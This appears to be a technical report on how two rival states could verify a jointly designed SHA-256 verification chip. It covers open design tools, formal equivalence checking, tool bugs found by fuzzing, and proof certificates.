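In **timing sign-off**, a program adds up the delays along every path, including those of the finished wires, and checks them at several combinations of temperature, voltage and transistor speed. GF180MCU's smaller-cell library has 15 timing files, covering supplies around 1.8, 3.3 and 5 V. If a state checks its chip with the 5 V files and the board supplies 3.3 V, the chip will be slower than the analysis predicted and may fail. In the SHA-256 module, the slowest path is probably the sum of seven numbers that produces the new `a`. At 10 MHz the module has 100 ns to finish that sum, which leaves plenty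 of room for error in either process.

**Design-rule check.** The last checks compare the drawing with the foundry's rules and the circuit with the netlist. Multanen and colleagues point out that each checking program needs the rules in its own language, so a kit's maintainers write the same rules several times. One version can miss an error that another catches. Foundries and shuttle operators therefore run their own check on the files they receive.

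**Metal fill.** Foundries polish each layer flat, and the polishing is uneven where a region has too little metal. Each kit therefore sets a minimum density, and a program fills the gaps with small metal shapes that connect to nothing. These shapes slow nearby signals slightly, so the timing check should include them. They are also missing from the netlist. Some foundries add the fill after the customer sends in the layout, and the inspecting state then needs the filled layout to compare with the chip.

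### How large a design the open flow can handle

Basilisk, the chip that Sauter and colleagues worked on, is the best evidence that the open flow can handle large designs. It is a 64-bit processor chip that runs Linux, and the team built it from open RTL with Yosys, OpenROAD and IHP's kit. Benini and colleagues report that it measures 34 mm² and contains logic equivalent to 1.14 million NAND gates, plus 24 memory macros. They say it is about five times the size of the largest earlier chip made entirely with open tools and an open kit.

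The finished chip runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage, about a fifth slower than the 77 MHz the team predicted from the netlist. A netlist has no real wires, so some slowdown was likely. Two states that share a clock should set its speed only after measuring both chips.

Commercial tools still do better than open ones. Sauter and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the logic area and longest delay from their open flow were within 50% of what a commercial synthesis program achieved. Multanen and colleagues found that the commercial result was 8.3% smaller for CVA6, the processor core inside Basilisk, and 31.7% smaller for a signal-processing core. A verification chip can usually tolerate these gaps. For dual fabrication, it may matter more that anyone can rerun the open flow, whereas commercial licences often restrict what users can share.

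In April 2026, the ETH group was preparing a large chip on a smaller, 22 nm process with open tools. It had raised the chip's expected clock speed from 231 to 360 MHz by improving the tools and their settings.

### One design on several processes

Engineers routinely build the same RTL on several processes. *Hardware Design and Analysis of the ACE and WAGE Ciphers* (2019) reports layout results for two encryption designs in four commercial cell libraries, two at 65 nm and one each at 90 and 130 nm. Versions that process more bits per clock cycle take up more area, by roughly the same proportion in every library. That suggests a design team can compare its options on one process and expect a similar ranking on another.

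Published area and speed figures for SHA-256 cores vary widely. CAST, which sells ready-made designs, gives results for one core on two TSMC processes. The open-source project secworks gives results for a 40 nm process. *Custom ASIC Design for SHA-256 Using Open-Source Tools* reviews earlier academic cores, including one for SMIC, a Chinese foundry.

| Core | Process | Area | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
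| CAST | TSMC 28 nm | 14,674 gate equivalents | 1,000 MHz |
| CAST | TSMC 16 nm | 17,963 gate equivalents | 1,400 MHz |
| secworks | 40 nm low-power | 14,200 µm² | 250 MHz |
| Dadda and colleagues | ST 180 nm | 164,856 µm² | 819 MHz |
| Bai and Li | SMIC 180 nm | 211,955 µm² | 208 MHz |

A gate equivalent is the area of the smallest two-input NAND gate in the library, so sizes in this unit can be compared across processes. CAST's core takes 22% more gate equivalents at 16 nm, probably because synthesis targeted a higher clock speed. CAST's figures come from before layout, so finished chips would probably be somewhat slower. The two 180 nm cores differ fourfold in speed, mostly because of their designs. Dadda and colleagues split the additions into stages with registers between them, while Bai and Li shortened the path in another way. A common reference design removes that source of variation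 because both states start from the same registers.

Small SHA-256 designs also exist on open processes. For example, Tiny Tapeout's *SHA-256 Processor*, a contributor's design on a SKY130 run, uses a 50 MHz clock.

CAST's throughput works out to 65 ticks per block, the same as the 64 rounds and final addition in the SHA-256 module. At 100 MHz on an old process, a core like that would hash about 790 million bits per second, so a full gateway at the link speed Cankaya and colleagues plan for would need 127 parallel copies. At CAST's 28 nm gate count, the copies would total about 1.9 million gate equivalents. That is well above Basilisk's logic, although many copies of one small block are easier to lay out than a processor of the same size.

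### Open tools from China

China has its own open programs for physical design. *iEDA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tools from Peng Cheng Laboratory, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and several universities. Sauter and colleagues noted that the tools had already produced layouts at 110 and 28 nm, though their documentation was mostly in Chinese. The tools are not tied to Chinese foundries, and the project's repository includes scripts that build a small test circuit with SKY130.

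The iEDA developers have since joined the ECOS Team, which helps maintain ICsprout's kit. Their newer package, ECOS Studio, uses Yosys for synthesis, the team's own ECC-Tools for placement and routing, and KLayout for viewing the layout. In the conference talk *ECOS Studio*, 王 (2026), an engineer at the Institute of Computing Technology, reported that the team had fabricated a small 100 MHz RISC-V processor chip on the 55 nm process.

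Each side could therefore lay out the reference design with tools that its own engineers wrote and can read. If both start from Yosys, however, a bug that changes the logic during synthesis could appear in both netlists, and the two chips would then match each other but not the reference design.

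## Proving that each netlist matches the common design

A direct comparison of the two netlists would miss such a bug, so the proofs compare each netlist with the reference design. If both netlists give the same outputs as the reference design for every input, they must also give the same outputs as each other. Each additional state needs only one more proof, so five states need five proofs, whereas comparing every pair would take ten. Each proof is probably easier as well, because the reference design's RTL is fairly plain, while two netlists from different libraries have each been heavily optimised and may share little structure.

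This argument works only if the reference design has exactly one correct output for every input, so the states have to keep Verilog's X value out of it. According to *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, YosysHQ's open equivalence checker, EQY, accepts either 0 or 1 from the netlist wherever the reference design has an X, so it would pass two netlists that differ from each other there.

The states can test for X values before fabrication. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes how Intel engineers compared a design with itself while letting every register without a reset start at any value, separately in each copy. If the checker finds a difference, an unset value can reach a pin.

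### Cutting the circuit at the registers

A chip's output can depend on everything that has reached its pins since the last reset. Equivalence checkers avoid that history by proving one clock tick at a time. Write s for the contents of all the registers and x for the values on the input pins. The reference design determines the next register contents, next(s, x), and the output pins, out(s, x). The netlist has its own versions, next′ and out′. The checker tries to prove, for every s and every x, that

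next(s, x) = next′(s, x) and out(s, x) = out′(s, x).

If both circuits hold the same contents after a reset, they hold the same contents one tick later, and therefore two ticks later, and so on. A proof about one tick covers any length of time. In practice it goes like this:

1. The checker pairs each register in the reference design with a register in the netlist, and each pin with its counterpart.
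2. It cuts both circuits at the registers, treating every register's output as a free input. The logic that remains has no memory.
3. It divides that logic into cones. A cone is everything found by walking back from one register input or output pin until the walk reaches other registers or input pins. The point where the cone ends is a compare point.
4. It joins each pair of cones in a miter, a circuit that feeds the same inputs to both cones and outputs 1 when their results differ.
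5. It asks a SAT solver for an input that makes the miter output 1.

A SAT solver is a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses. Each gate becomes a few clauses. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output y, the clauses "a or not y", "b or not y" and "y or not a or not b" force y to equal a AND b. A final clause requires the miter's output to be 1. If the solver finds a solution, it has found an input on which the netlist is wrong. If it proves that no solution exists, the two cones are equal for every input.

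The same proof covers the reset if the reset takes effect on a clock tick, because the reset pin is then an ordinary input to the cones.

### A carry worked by hand

When a circuit adds two binary numbers, the carry out of each column is 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, where a and b are the column's own bits and c is the incoming carry. SHA-256's `Maj` is the same function. Suppose the reference design computes it as ab + ac + bc, where + means OR and letters written together mean AND. The synthesis program may instead produce ab + c(a ⊕ b), where ⊕ means exclusive-or, because the adder needs a ⊕ b for the column's sum anyway. A third version, ab + c, has a wiring fault that replaces a ⊕ b with a constant 1.

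| a | b | c | ab + ac + bc | ab + c(a ⊕ b) | Faulty: ab + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two versions agree in all eight rows. A solver can show this with fewer cases by splitting on c. Both formulas reduce to ab when c is 0 and to a + b when c is 1. No input makes the miter output 1, so the versions are equal.

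When c = 1, the faulty version outputs a constant 1, while the correct carry is a + b. These differ only when a and b are both 0, so the solver returns a = 0, b = 0, c = 1. An engineer can feed those values to the netlist and trace the wrong carry to the gate that caused it.

### Why simulation cannot replace the proof

With three inputs, simulating all eight cases proves that the netlist matches the design. In the SHA-256 module, however, the top bit of the new `a` depends on seven working words, one message-schedule word and the six-bit round counter. Those inputs total 262 bits and have about 7 × 10<sup>78</sup> combinations, too many to simulate.

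Random tests would still catch the faulty carry almost at once, since it is wrong in one case out of eight. But if a Trojan is triggered by a secret 64-bit pattern, a simulator running a billion random tests a second would need about 585 years on average to hit that pattern. The solver can find it by working backwards from the gates that recognise it, because those gates are in the netlist.

A Trojan that counts events needs its own registers, which have no counterparts in the reference design. The checker must treat their contents as unknown, so it reports a mismatch if they can change the value at any compare point.

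### Finding equal points inside the cones

A solver given only the whole miter of a large cone may run for days. But two versions of a circuit usually compute many of the same intermediate values, and the checker can prove those equal first. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called SAT sweeping, which the open-source program ABC uses in its `&cec` command.

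The checker feeds random inputs to the miter and records which internal wires carry the same value every time. It then works from the inputs towards the outputs, using the solver to check whether each matching pair is equal for all inputs. If the solver proves a pair equal, the checker merges the two wires, which simplifies the logic beyond them. If the solver finds an input that makes the wires differ, the checker can use that input to rule out other pairs.

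Two 32-bit adders can both pass the carry from column to column but compute it differently, one as ab + ac + bc and the other as ab + c(a ⊕ b). The top bit of the sum depends on 64 input bits, so checking it on every input would take 2<sup>64</sup> cases. Sweeping starts at the lowest column, proves the two carries equal and merges them. The next column's carries then depend only on the merged carry and two new input bits, so proving them equal is the eight-row problem above. Repeating this for each column replaces the 2<sup>64</sup> cases with about 30 small problems.

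Simulation is fast enough to find suspected pairs in much larger circuits. Chen and colleagues ran about a million rounds on an industrial arithmetic circuit of 12,499 gates in less than a tenth of a second and found 113 suspected pairs. They then dropped every pair whose logic had the same structure as an earlier pair's, which left 48 to prove.

### The compare points of the SHA-256 module

The SHA-256 module has 1,030 registers, plus two that track its three phases, and one output pin. That gives 1,033 compare points, most of which are easy to prove.

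| Compare points | Number | Logic in front of each one |
|---|---|---|
| Message schedule, all words except the newest | 480 | A choice between a few other registers |
| Message schedule, newest word | 32 | Sum of four numbers |
| Working words `b`, `c`, `d`, `f`, `g`, `h` | 192 | A copy of another register |
| Working words `a` and `e` | 64 | Sum of six or seven numbers |
| Running hash | 256 | Sum of two numbers |
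| Round counter and phase | 8 | A few gates |
| Data-out pin | 1 | A few gates |

Only 96 of the cones contain long sums. How hard these are to check depends on the synthesis program. If it adds the numbers in the same order as the RTL, the two versions share their intermediate sums, and sweeping should find them. Some programs rearrange long sums for speed, and few internal points may then match. The states could avoid this by putting the calculation of `T1` in its own module and telling the synthesis program to keep the module's boundary. The checker could then prove `T1` equal first and use it as a starting point for the rest. This would make the circuit somewhat slower, but at 10 MHz the module has plenty of time to spare.

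### What breaks the pairing of registers

**Renamed registers.** EQY pairs points by name, but synthesis often changes names. The user can write rules to translate them, for example to map a register's name in the RTL to the name of a flip-flop's output in the netlist. Engelhardt warns in *New Open Source Design Verification Tools from YosysHQ* that after synthesis with a different program, a wire may keep its name but carry a different signal. One user, fayalalebrun (2023), reported in *Unrelated cells sharing the same name can cause conflicting drivers* an error in which EQY matched one wire in the reference design to two in the netlist because all three had automatically generated names.

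A bad pairing can make a correct netlist fail, but it can't make a wrong one pass, provided that the pins are paired correctly and the paired registers hold matching values after reset. This is because the argument about one tick holds for any pairing under which all the cones prove equal. An inspecting state can therefore use the making state's list of pairs without having to trust it. It doesn't have to trust the list about inverted registers either, and the list only has to mark those pairs as opposite. For example, if one foundry's flip-flops can reset only to 0, the running hash may need 136 inverted registers, one for each 1 in its eight starting constants.

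**Re-encoded state machines.** The reference design might number its three phases 00, 01 and 10, while the synthesis program re-encodes them in three registers as 001, 010 and 100. EQY accepts a table of such translations, and YosysHQ's *Reference for .eqy file format* gives an example with these codes. Using the table assumes that the reference design never produces a value missing from it, here 11. An inspecting state should either prove this separately or agree with the other state to turn re-encoding off.

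In **retiming**, a synthesis program moves logic from one side of a register to the other to shorten a slow path. The register then holds a different value from the matching register in the common design, so the one-tick check fails even though the chip's outputs are right. Adding or removing a pipeline stage has the same effect. KiranKumar and colleagues recommend checking such changes over several ticks, but a verification chip with a slow clock doesn't need retiming.

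To save power, a synthesis program can use clock gating, which stops the clock to registers that don't need to change, such as the running hash during the 64 rounds. The RTL usually describes the same behaviour as a choice between loading a new value and keeping the old one, so the checker has to recognise that the two are equivalent. KiranKumar and colleagues compare a version with gating switched off against one with gating on, and sometimes have to restrict the inputs to realistic values before the proof will finish.

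A scan chain links a chip's registers so that test machines can reach them, and it puts a selector in front of every register. Equivalence proofs usually deal with this by fixing the test pin at 0. Intel's engineers do something similar when they add a feature to an existing design, keeping the feature off to show that the old behaviour survives. Neither proof covers what happens with the pin at 1 or the feature on. With the test pin at 1, someone could read or overwrite all 1,032 registers in the SHA-256 module. An inspecting state should ask for a netlist that has no scan chain, or one that wires the test signal permanently to 0 inside the chip, so that the proof needs no assumption about the pin.

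### Proofs across several ticks

Where registers can't be paired, the checker has to compare the circuits over time, which is called sequential equivalence checking. Suppose the reference design stores two input bits, x and y, in registers p and q, and sends p AND q to a pin. After retiming, the netlist computes x AND y first and stores the result in a single register, r. The pin carries the same value at every tick. But r has no counterpart in the reference design, and a one-tick check that treats p, q and r as free inputs will report a difference at p = 1, q = 1, r = 0, a combination that never occurs in a working chip.

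A common way round this is k-induction, which has two parts:

1. **Base case:** starting from reset, the outputs agree for the first k ticks.
2. **Step:** if the outputs have agreed for k ticks in a row, whatever the registers held at the start, they agree on the next tick too.

In the example, k = 1 is enough. After a reset, all three registers hold 0, so the pins agree. One tick later p holds x, q holds y and r holds x AND y, so the pins agree again.

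An induction proof needs both a base case and an induction step. Yosys's older `equiv_induct` command proves only the step. According to YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking*, it shows that circuits that have matched for a given number of cycles will keep matching, but confidence that they match at the start has to come from simulation. When one state checks another's netlist, the base case should also be proved.

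The induction step can fail for a correct circuit because it also covers register contents that no sequence of inputs can produce. For example, a netlist might have a spare register that is 0 after reset, never changes, and inverts the output pin whenever both the register and an input called `t` are 1. If this register starts at 1, the outputs agree until `t` becomes 1 and then differ. Because `t` can stay at 0 for any number of cycles, induction fails for every value of k, although the register can never become 1 in normal use.

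An engineer would normally deal with this by proving that the spare register always holds 0, then giving that fact to the solver. Some proof methods look for such facts automatically. But a rival state should be slow to rely on that proof, since a voltage glitch or a laser pulse could set the register to 1 in a real chip. Between rivals, it is better to remove the register.

Other tools copy the circuit once for each tick and compare the copies as one large circuit without memory. The proof then covers only as many ticks as there are copies. One SHA-256 block takes 577 ticks, so covering it would take 577 copies of the module. The proof at paired registers needs one copy and covers every message.

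Sequential proofs also quickly become too large, since the checker has to hold both designs at once. KiranKumar and colleagues prove the biggest blocks separately, then treat them as black boxes while checking how they connect. They also reuse earlier proofs. Proving every arithmetic operation of a graphics design from scratch took three to five days on ten machines. Comparing the new version with the last proven version, in groups of operations, took less than an hour on one machine. States could do the same when a process kit changes slightly, provided that the inspecting state has itself run every proof in the chain.

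### Hard arithmetic and inconclusive results

Some equivalent circuits are very hard to prove equivalent. According to Chen and colleagues, modern SAT solvers can't prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers match. Long chains of exclusive-or gates cause the difficulty. Changing any one input of a chain flips its output, so a solver can't rule anything out until it has fixed every input, and in the worst case the proof grows exponentially with the chain's length.

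How hard a pair is to check depends less on its number of inputs than on its kind of logic. In the 12,499-gate circuit, a leading solver failed to settle ten of the 48 pairs after an hour on each, though those ten had only 28 to 32 inputs. It settled pairs with 64 and 96 inputs in under a hundredth of a second.

Trying every input combination is faster for small cones full of exclusive-or gates. Chen and colleagues do this with exact simulation, which tests many combinations at once by packing them into long binary words. It finished all ten hard pairs in under two and a half minutes each. A cone with 32 inputs takes up to about four minutes and one with 40 takes about half a day, so 262 inputs is infeasible. Their program HybridCEC uses either the solver or exact simulation on each pair, depending on how many exclusive-or chains the pair contains. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, with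 an hour allowed for each, HybridCEC proved 45 and ABC's `&cec` proved 25.

The SHA-256 module has no multipliers, so it should avoid the worst of this difficulty. A chip that also signs its records may not, because most common signature schemes multiply numbers hundreds of bits long. Signature schemes built entirely from hash functions avoid multiplication and would be much easier to check, but their signatures are longer.

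Commercial tools run into the same limits. Cadence's product page *Conformal Smart LEC* acknowledges long run times and sometimes inconclusive results, and advertises spreading the proof over hundreds of processors. In *Conformal LEC can't finish at analyze abort step. How do I proceed?*, the engineer mxlusereight described a Conformal run on a customer's heavily optimised netlist, with 241,112 compare points, that had hung for five days. The same engineer's test run on a simpler netlist had finished in about a day.

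Between rivals, an unproved point has to count as a failure, although an engineer in ordinary chipmaking may accept a few after extra simulation. A state that wanted to hide something in the chip it makes could put it behind logic that solvers can't handle. If a point is unproved for an innocent reason, the state can nearly always fix it by synthesising that part again with less optimisation.

### What each tool can prove

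EQY is the open tool that fits the job most directly, since it reads both RTL and netlists and handles registers. It matches points by name, splits the design into small partitions along those points, and tries to prove each partition equal. If one proof method is inconclusive, it tries the next. Engelhardt reports that partitioning scales much better than a single miter for the whole design and shows which part is causing trouble.

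Partitions can also be too small. If register b always holds the opposite of register a, synthesis may replace a ⊕ b with a constant 1, and the checker can confirm this only if the partition includes the logic that keeps them opposite. The user then has to tell EQY to group registers a and b. YosysHQ's *EQY Strategies* warns that EQY's simplest method can't prove every partition because it relies on k-induction.

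ABC compares only circuits without memory, so another program must first cut the designs at their registers. *Formal Verification Tooling* describes `circt-lec`, an equivalence checker from CIRCT, an open compiler project for hardware. It takes two modules in CIRCT's own format, whose inputs and outputs must match in number and type, and uses the Z3 solver to check whether they are equivalent. In the worked example, it proves that multiplying a number by two equals adding it to itself.

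Two newer projects have narrower aims. NLnet's *Timing Modeling and Integrated Verification in Naja* describes a grant, starting in June 2025, for equivalence checking of small changes to a netlist after synthesis. Keplertech, the company behind it, makes a checker, Kepler-Formal, that appears to need the same registers and cell names in both netlists. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese tool that compares hardware with programs. In one test, the tool proved that a netlist from Yosys matched a short program that multiplies and adds 8-bit numbers. When the output was widened to 32 bits, the tool found a mismatch and traced it to how the Verilog handled negative numbers. It doesn't target designs made mostly of control logic. For dual fabrication, it may be most useful a step earlier, for checking the reference design's round logic against a plain C version of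 the SHA-256 standard.

The main commercial checkers are Cadence's Conformal and Synopsys's Formality. Zhu and colleagues describe Formality as widely used for the final check between RTL and gates.

| Tool | What it compares | Main restrictions | Reported run times |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQY | RTL and netlists, with registers | Needs matching names or rules; some partitions defeat it | Not given |
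| ABC `&cec` | Circuits without memory | Weak on multipliers | 25 of 50 arithmetic circuits, an hour allowed for each |
| HybridCEC | Circuits without memory | Exact simulation only for small cones | 45 of the same 50 |
| `circt-lec` | Two modules in CIRCT's format | Ports must match | Not given |
| Kepler-Formal | A netlist before and after changes | Same registers and names, apparently | Not given |
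| EquivFusion | C++, PyTorch, Chisel, Verilog and netlists | Several ticks only up to a fixed number; not for control logic | Not given |
| Conformal | RTL and netlists | Commercial licence; sometimes inconclusive | From a day to a five-day hang, from one user |
| Formality | RTL and netlists | Commercial licence | Not given |

None of the reported times is for a SHA-256 core. The module has about a thousand compare points, and the design that hung Conformal had more than 200 times as many, so a proof on an ordinary computer seems realistic. The states should run one before they commit to the design. They can use different checkers, which also reduces how much either must trust a single program.

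### The check in the open design flows

The open flows don't run this proof from end to end by default. OpenLane, the predecessor of LibreLane, once had a switch for comparing the netlist at each stage with the one before it. It was off by default and made the flow much slower. The code change *Remove LEC* deleted both the switch and the Yosys script that ran the comparison. LibreLane can use EQY to check the netlist against the RTL, according to the teaching site ocdcpro.

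OpenROAD's flow scripts include a check that, according to the documentation's list of clock tree settings, confirms only that the program's timing repairs haven't changed the logic. These repairs add buffers, swap cells for stronger ones and copy gates. Synthesis happens before them, so the check would not catch a synthesis bug.

In May 2026, *global LEC check* (nanocoh, 2026) proposed extending the check to synthesis and the final netlist. The code came from a Keplertech branch, and the proposal was still open in mid-June. It would compare the final netlist with the synthesized netlist, which would cover placement, the clock tree and routing, but it would still not compare either netlist with the RTL.

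A state using these scripts therefore has to add that proof itself, and Engelhardt shows how with EQY, on a small design that OpenLane built for SKY130. For the SHA-256 module, a similar set-up file might look like this, with `gold` for the reference design and `gate` for the netlist:

```
[gold]
read_verilog sha256.v

[gate]
read_verilog cells.v sha256_final.v

[script]
prep -top sha256
async2sync

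[strategy sat]
use sat
depth 2
```

The `async2sync` line converts asynchronous resets to synchronous ones so that both sides follow the same convention. Checking the final netlist, after routing, lets a single proof cover synthesis and every later change to the logic.

The file `cells.v`, which holds the process kit's Verilog model of each standard cell, took more work than the rest in Engelhardt's example. Yosys couldn't read SkyWater's models as supplied, so a colleague wrote a script to convert them. The script replaced parts that Yosys doesn't support, rewrote a few storage cells by hand, and assumed that the power supply is always good. An inspecting state should read the converted file closely, because the proof assumes that the models correctly describe what every cell does. The layout checks have to establish whether the cells drawn in the layout match the models.

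## Which design tools have to be trusted

The equivalence proof relies on the cell models and several programs, but not on the synthesis program. Even if that program were full of bugs or came from the rival's intelligence service, a netlist that computed the wrong function would fail the proof. Placement and routing programs don't have to be trusted either, because the proof checks the final netlist and LVS checks the layout. Each state can therefore use whatever synthesis and layout software it likes, at least as far as the chip's logical function is concerned.

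The software that does the checking is different, because nothing later in the chain catches its mistakes.

| Part | What an error in it can do |
|---|---|
| Verilog reader | Give the reference design a meaning that its text doesn't have |
| Cell models | Describe a cell as a gate that it isn't |
| Equivalence checker | Skip a compare point or build the wrong miter |
| SAT solver | Report that no input exposes a difference when one does |
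| Layout extractor | Miss a transistor or a wire in the drawing |
| Compiler and computer | Change any of the programs above as they run |

An equivalence checker's mistake is dangerous only when it passes two circuits that differ. An engineer can test a reported difference in any simulator, but a report that the circuits are equal normally provides no specific case to test.

### How often the tools make mistakes

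Researchers look for mistakes in design tools by fuzzing them, which means feeding them many random inputs and checking the results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (Herklotz and Wickerson, 2020) describes Verismith, a program that generates random but valid Verilog. It passes each design to a synthesis tool, runs an equivalence check on the netlist, and cuts any failing design down to a small one that still fails. Herklotz and Wickerson spent 18,000 processor-hours testing Yosys and four commercial FPGA tools.

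| Tool | Designs tested | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 27.1% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 2.3% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 2.4% |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 1.1% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | None |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 39.5% |

These rates probably overstate the risk to an ordinary design, because random Verilog is stranger than what engineers write and one bug can cause thousands of failures. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite came from a single function for signed numbers. Herklotz and Wickerson reported seven distinct cases of wrong netlists to the tools' makers, four in Yosys and three in Vivado.

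One of the Yosys bugs affected the expression `1'b1 >> (w * 3'b110)`, which shifts a 1 to the right by six times `w`. Because `w` has three bits, Verilog keeps only the lowest three bits of the product. If `w` is 4, the product is 24, or 11000 in binary, so the expression should shift by 0 and return 1. Yosys kept the whole product, shifted by 24, and returned 0.

Newer versions of a design tool are not always safer. When Herklotz and Wickerson ran the same designs through four versions of Vivado, 15 designs failed in all four, and versions 2017.4 and 2018.2 each failed on designs that the previous version had handled correctly.

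Later work keeps finding bugs. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 16 new ones found in FPGA synthesis tools over three months, all of which the developers confirmed. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) lists wrong netlists from Vivado and Quartus, several involving bit selection, shifts or signed numbers. Solt and Razavi (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, tested four open-source tools (Yosys and three simulators) by running the same random designs through several simulators and comparing the outputs. They found 31 new bugs, 20 of which made a tool translate a design incorrectly. As *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) points out, a simulator bug can let a faulty design pass its tests, and the design then fails in silicon.

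Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, applied fuzzing to placement and routing. They put 57,316 random netlists through Vivado and compared each one before and after, since Vivado also simplifies the logic at this stage. About 3.3% no longer matched, and the team isolated two bugs. In one, which Vivado's owner AMD has since fixed, Vivado replaced a signal that was always 1 with a constant 0. The true number of errors could be higher, because the SAT solver proved only 3,475 of the netlists equivalent within its time limit, and the evidence for most of the others is a simulation with 100,000 random inputs. The comparison also doesn't cover the physical wiring, so it would miss two wires that Vivado had accidentally joined.

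Equivalence checkers have bugs too. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three commercial programs that compare chip designs with software written in C++ or SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. They generated small programs that take no input, ran each one to find its result, and used the checker to try to prove that the program always produces that result. If a checker wrongly rejected the correct result and reported a different one, they used it to try to prove the wrong result, and it usually succeeded.

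They found 16 bugs, including nine in which a checker accepted a false equivalence. The vendors have confirmed seven of the nine. One checker treated the floating-point number 1 and the integer 1 as equal, although their bits are different. Each bug appeared only when two or three language features were combined, so testing the features one at a time would have missed them all.

Comparing RTL with a netlist is easier because the checker doesn't have to interpret C++ number types. Even so, the results are a good reason not to base an agreement on one vendor's claim that its checker is sound.

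### When one program reads both sides

A wrong netlist can get through by accident only if the synthesis program makes a mistake and the checker misses it. That is unlikely if the two programs have nothing in common. But in the EQY set-up for the SHA-256 module, Yosys reads `sha256.v` once to make the netlist and again to check it.

The mixing function `s0` includes a shift of a 32-bit word three places to the right, which should fill the three empty places at the top with 0s. If a bug in Yosys's reader filled them with copies of the word's top bit instead, synthesis would produce a netlist that computes `s0` incorrectly for half of all words. The checker would read the reference design with the same bug, arrive at the same wrong function, and prove all 1,033 compare points equal.

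Running the published SHA-256 test values on the netlist or the finished chip would immediately expose the mistake in this example. A misreading that affects the output only for rare inputs would be harder to find.

Herklotz and Wickerson warn that, for this reason, their tests could miss Yosys bugs. They suggest comparing Yosys's netlist with one from a different synthesis program, so that Yosys no longer reads the original design during the check.

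A hostile state could use a reader bug deliberately. In *Lost in Translation*, Solt and Razavi built small pieces of Verilog that should always output 0 but output 1 after a buggy tool has translated them. Someone reading the Verilog would conclude that any logic enabled by such a signal never runs, but in the netlist it does. They used this to hide a backdoor in a copy of the CVA6 processor core. Their attacker contributes to the design or to a tool that processes it. Under dual fabrication, a state that helped write the reference design could plant such a signal, and if both states used Yosys for both synthesis and equivalence checking, every proof would pass.

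The states can reduce this risk by keeping the reference design simple. Sauter and colleagues needed four extra programs before Yosys could read Basilisk's source, which is in SystemVerilog, a larger successor to Verilog. Two of them rewrite the code into simpler forms, and an error in either could change the design before synthesis starts. A design in plain Verilog doesn't need these programs. It can also avoid signed numbers, computed bit positions and operands of different widths, which caused several of the bugs above, because SHA-256 needs only unsigned 32-bit additions, simple bitwise logic, and shifts and rotations by fixed amounts.

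### Two independent readers

The other remedy is to read the design with a second program that shares no code with the first. The equivalence checker from Zhu and colleagues reads Verilog with a parser called slang. If State A synthesises with Yosys and State B checks the result with a slang-based program, a misreading goes undetected only if both programs make it. That can still happen where the Verilog standard is easy to misunderstand. The states should also check where each program's code comes from. CXXRTL, one of the simulators that Solt and Razavi tested, is part of Yosys, so its agreement with Yosys is weak evidence that Yosys read the design correctly.

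Verilog is difficult for tools to read, so it may be easiest to read it only once. The states could use several different readers to convert the reference design into netlists of generic gates, prove the netlists equivalent, and publish one of them beside the Verilog. Every later proof would start from that netlist. A netlist contains little more than names and connections, so each state could write its own short program to read it. Reviewers would still work from the Verilog, since nobody can usefully review thousands of unlabelled gates.

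### Certificates from the solver

The states don't have to trust a SAT solver, which is a large program with many optimisations, because it can write a proof that a much simpler program checks. The usual formats for these proofs are DRAT and LRAT.

Here is a tiny problem with two variables, p and q, and four clauses:

1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

No values satisfy all four. The solver shows this by adding clauses that follow from the ones already there, until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Written in LRAT, with 1 for p and 2 for q, the proof has two lines:

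```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which is "p", and cites clauses 1 and 2. The check assumes p is false. Clause 1 then forces q to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, so p must be true. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes p true, clause 3 then makes q true, and clause 4 rules that out.

A DRAT certificate leaves out most of the reasons for its steps, so its checker has to search for them. An LRAT certificate lists the reasons, so its checker only has to follow the list and can be short enough for an engineer to read in full. Researchers have also written LRAT checkers in proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) and proved them correct.

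With a certificate, the states don't have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the program that turned the circuits into clauses. If that program left out a compare point, the certificate would be a valid proof of the wrong statement. Each state should therefore generate the clauses itself. A certificate fits only one exact list of clauses, so the states would need a common rule for numbering the variables, or the inspecting state could run the solver again and produce its own certificate.

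Certificates can also be very large for hard problems, and some fast methods don't produce them. When Chen and colleagues' program checks a cone by trying every input, for instance, it produces no list of clauses to replay, so another program would have to try every input again. Most cones in the SHA-256 module are simple enough that neither problem should matter.

### Programs with a proof of correctness

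Some researchers go further and prove that a tool is correct for every design it accepts. Andreas Lööw wrote Lutsig, a synthesis program for a subset of Verilog, and proved in the HOL4 proof assistant that its netlists match their source. Lutsig targets a class of FPGAs, so someone would have to extend it to a foundry's standard cells. Its users still have to trust HOL4 and the proof's definition of what Verilog means.

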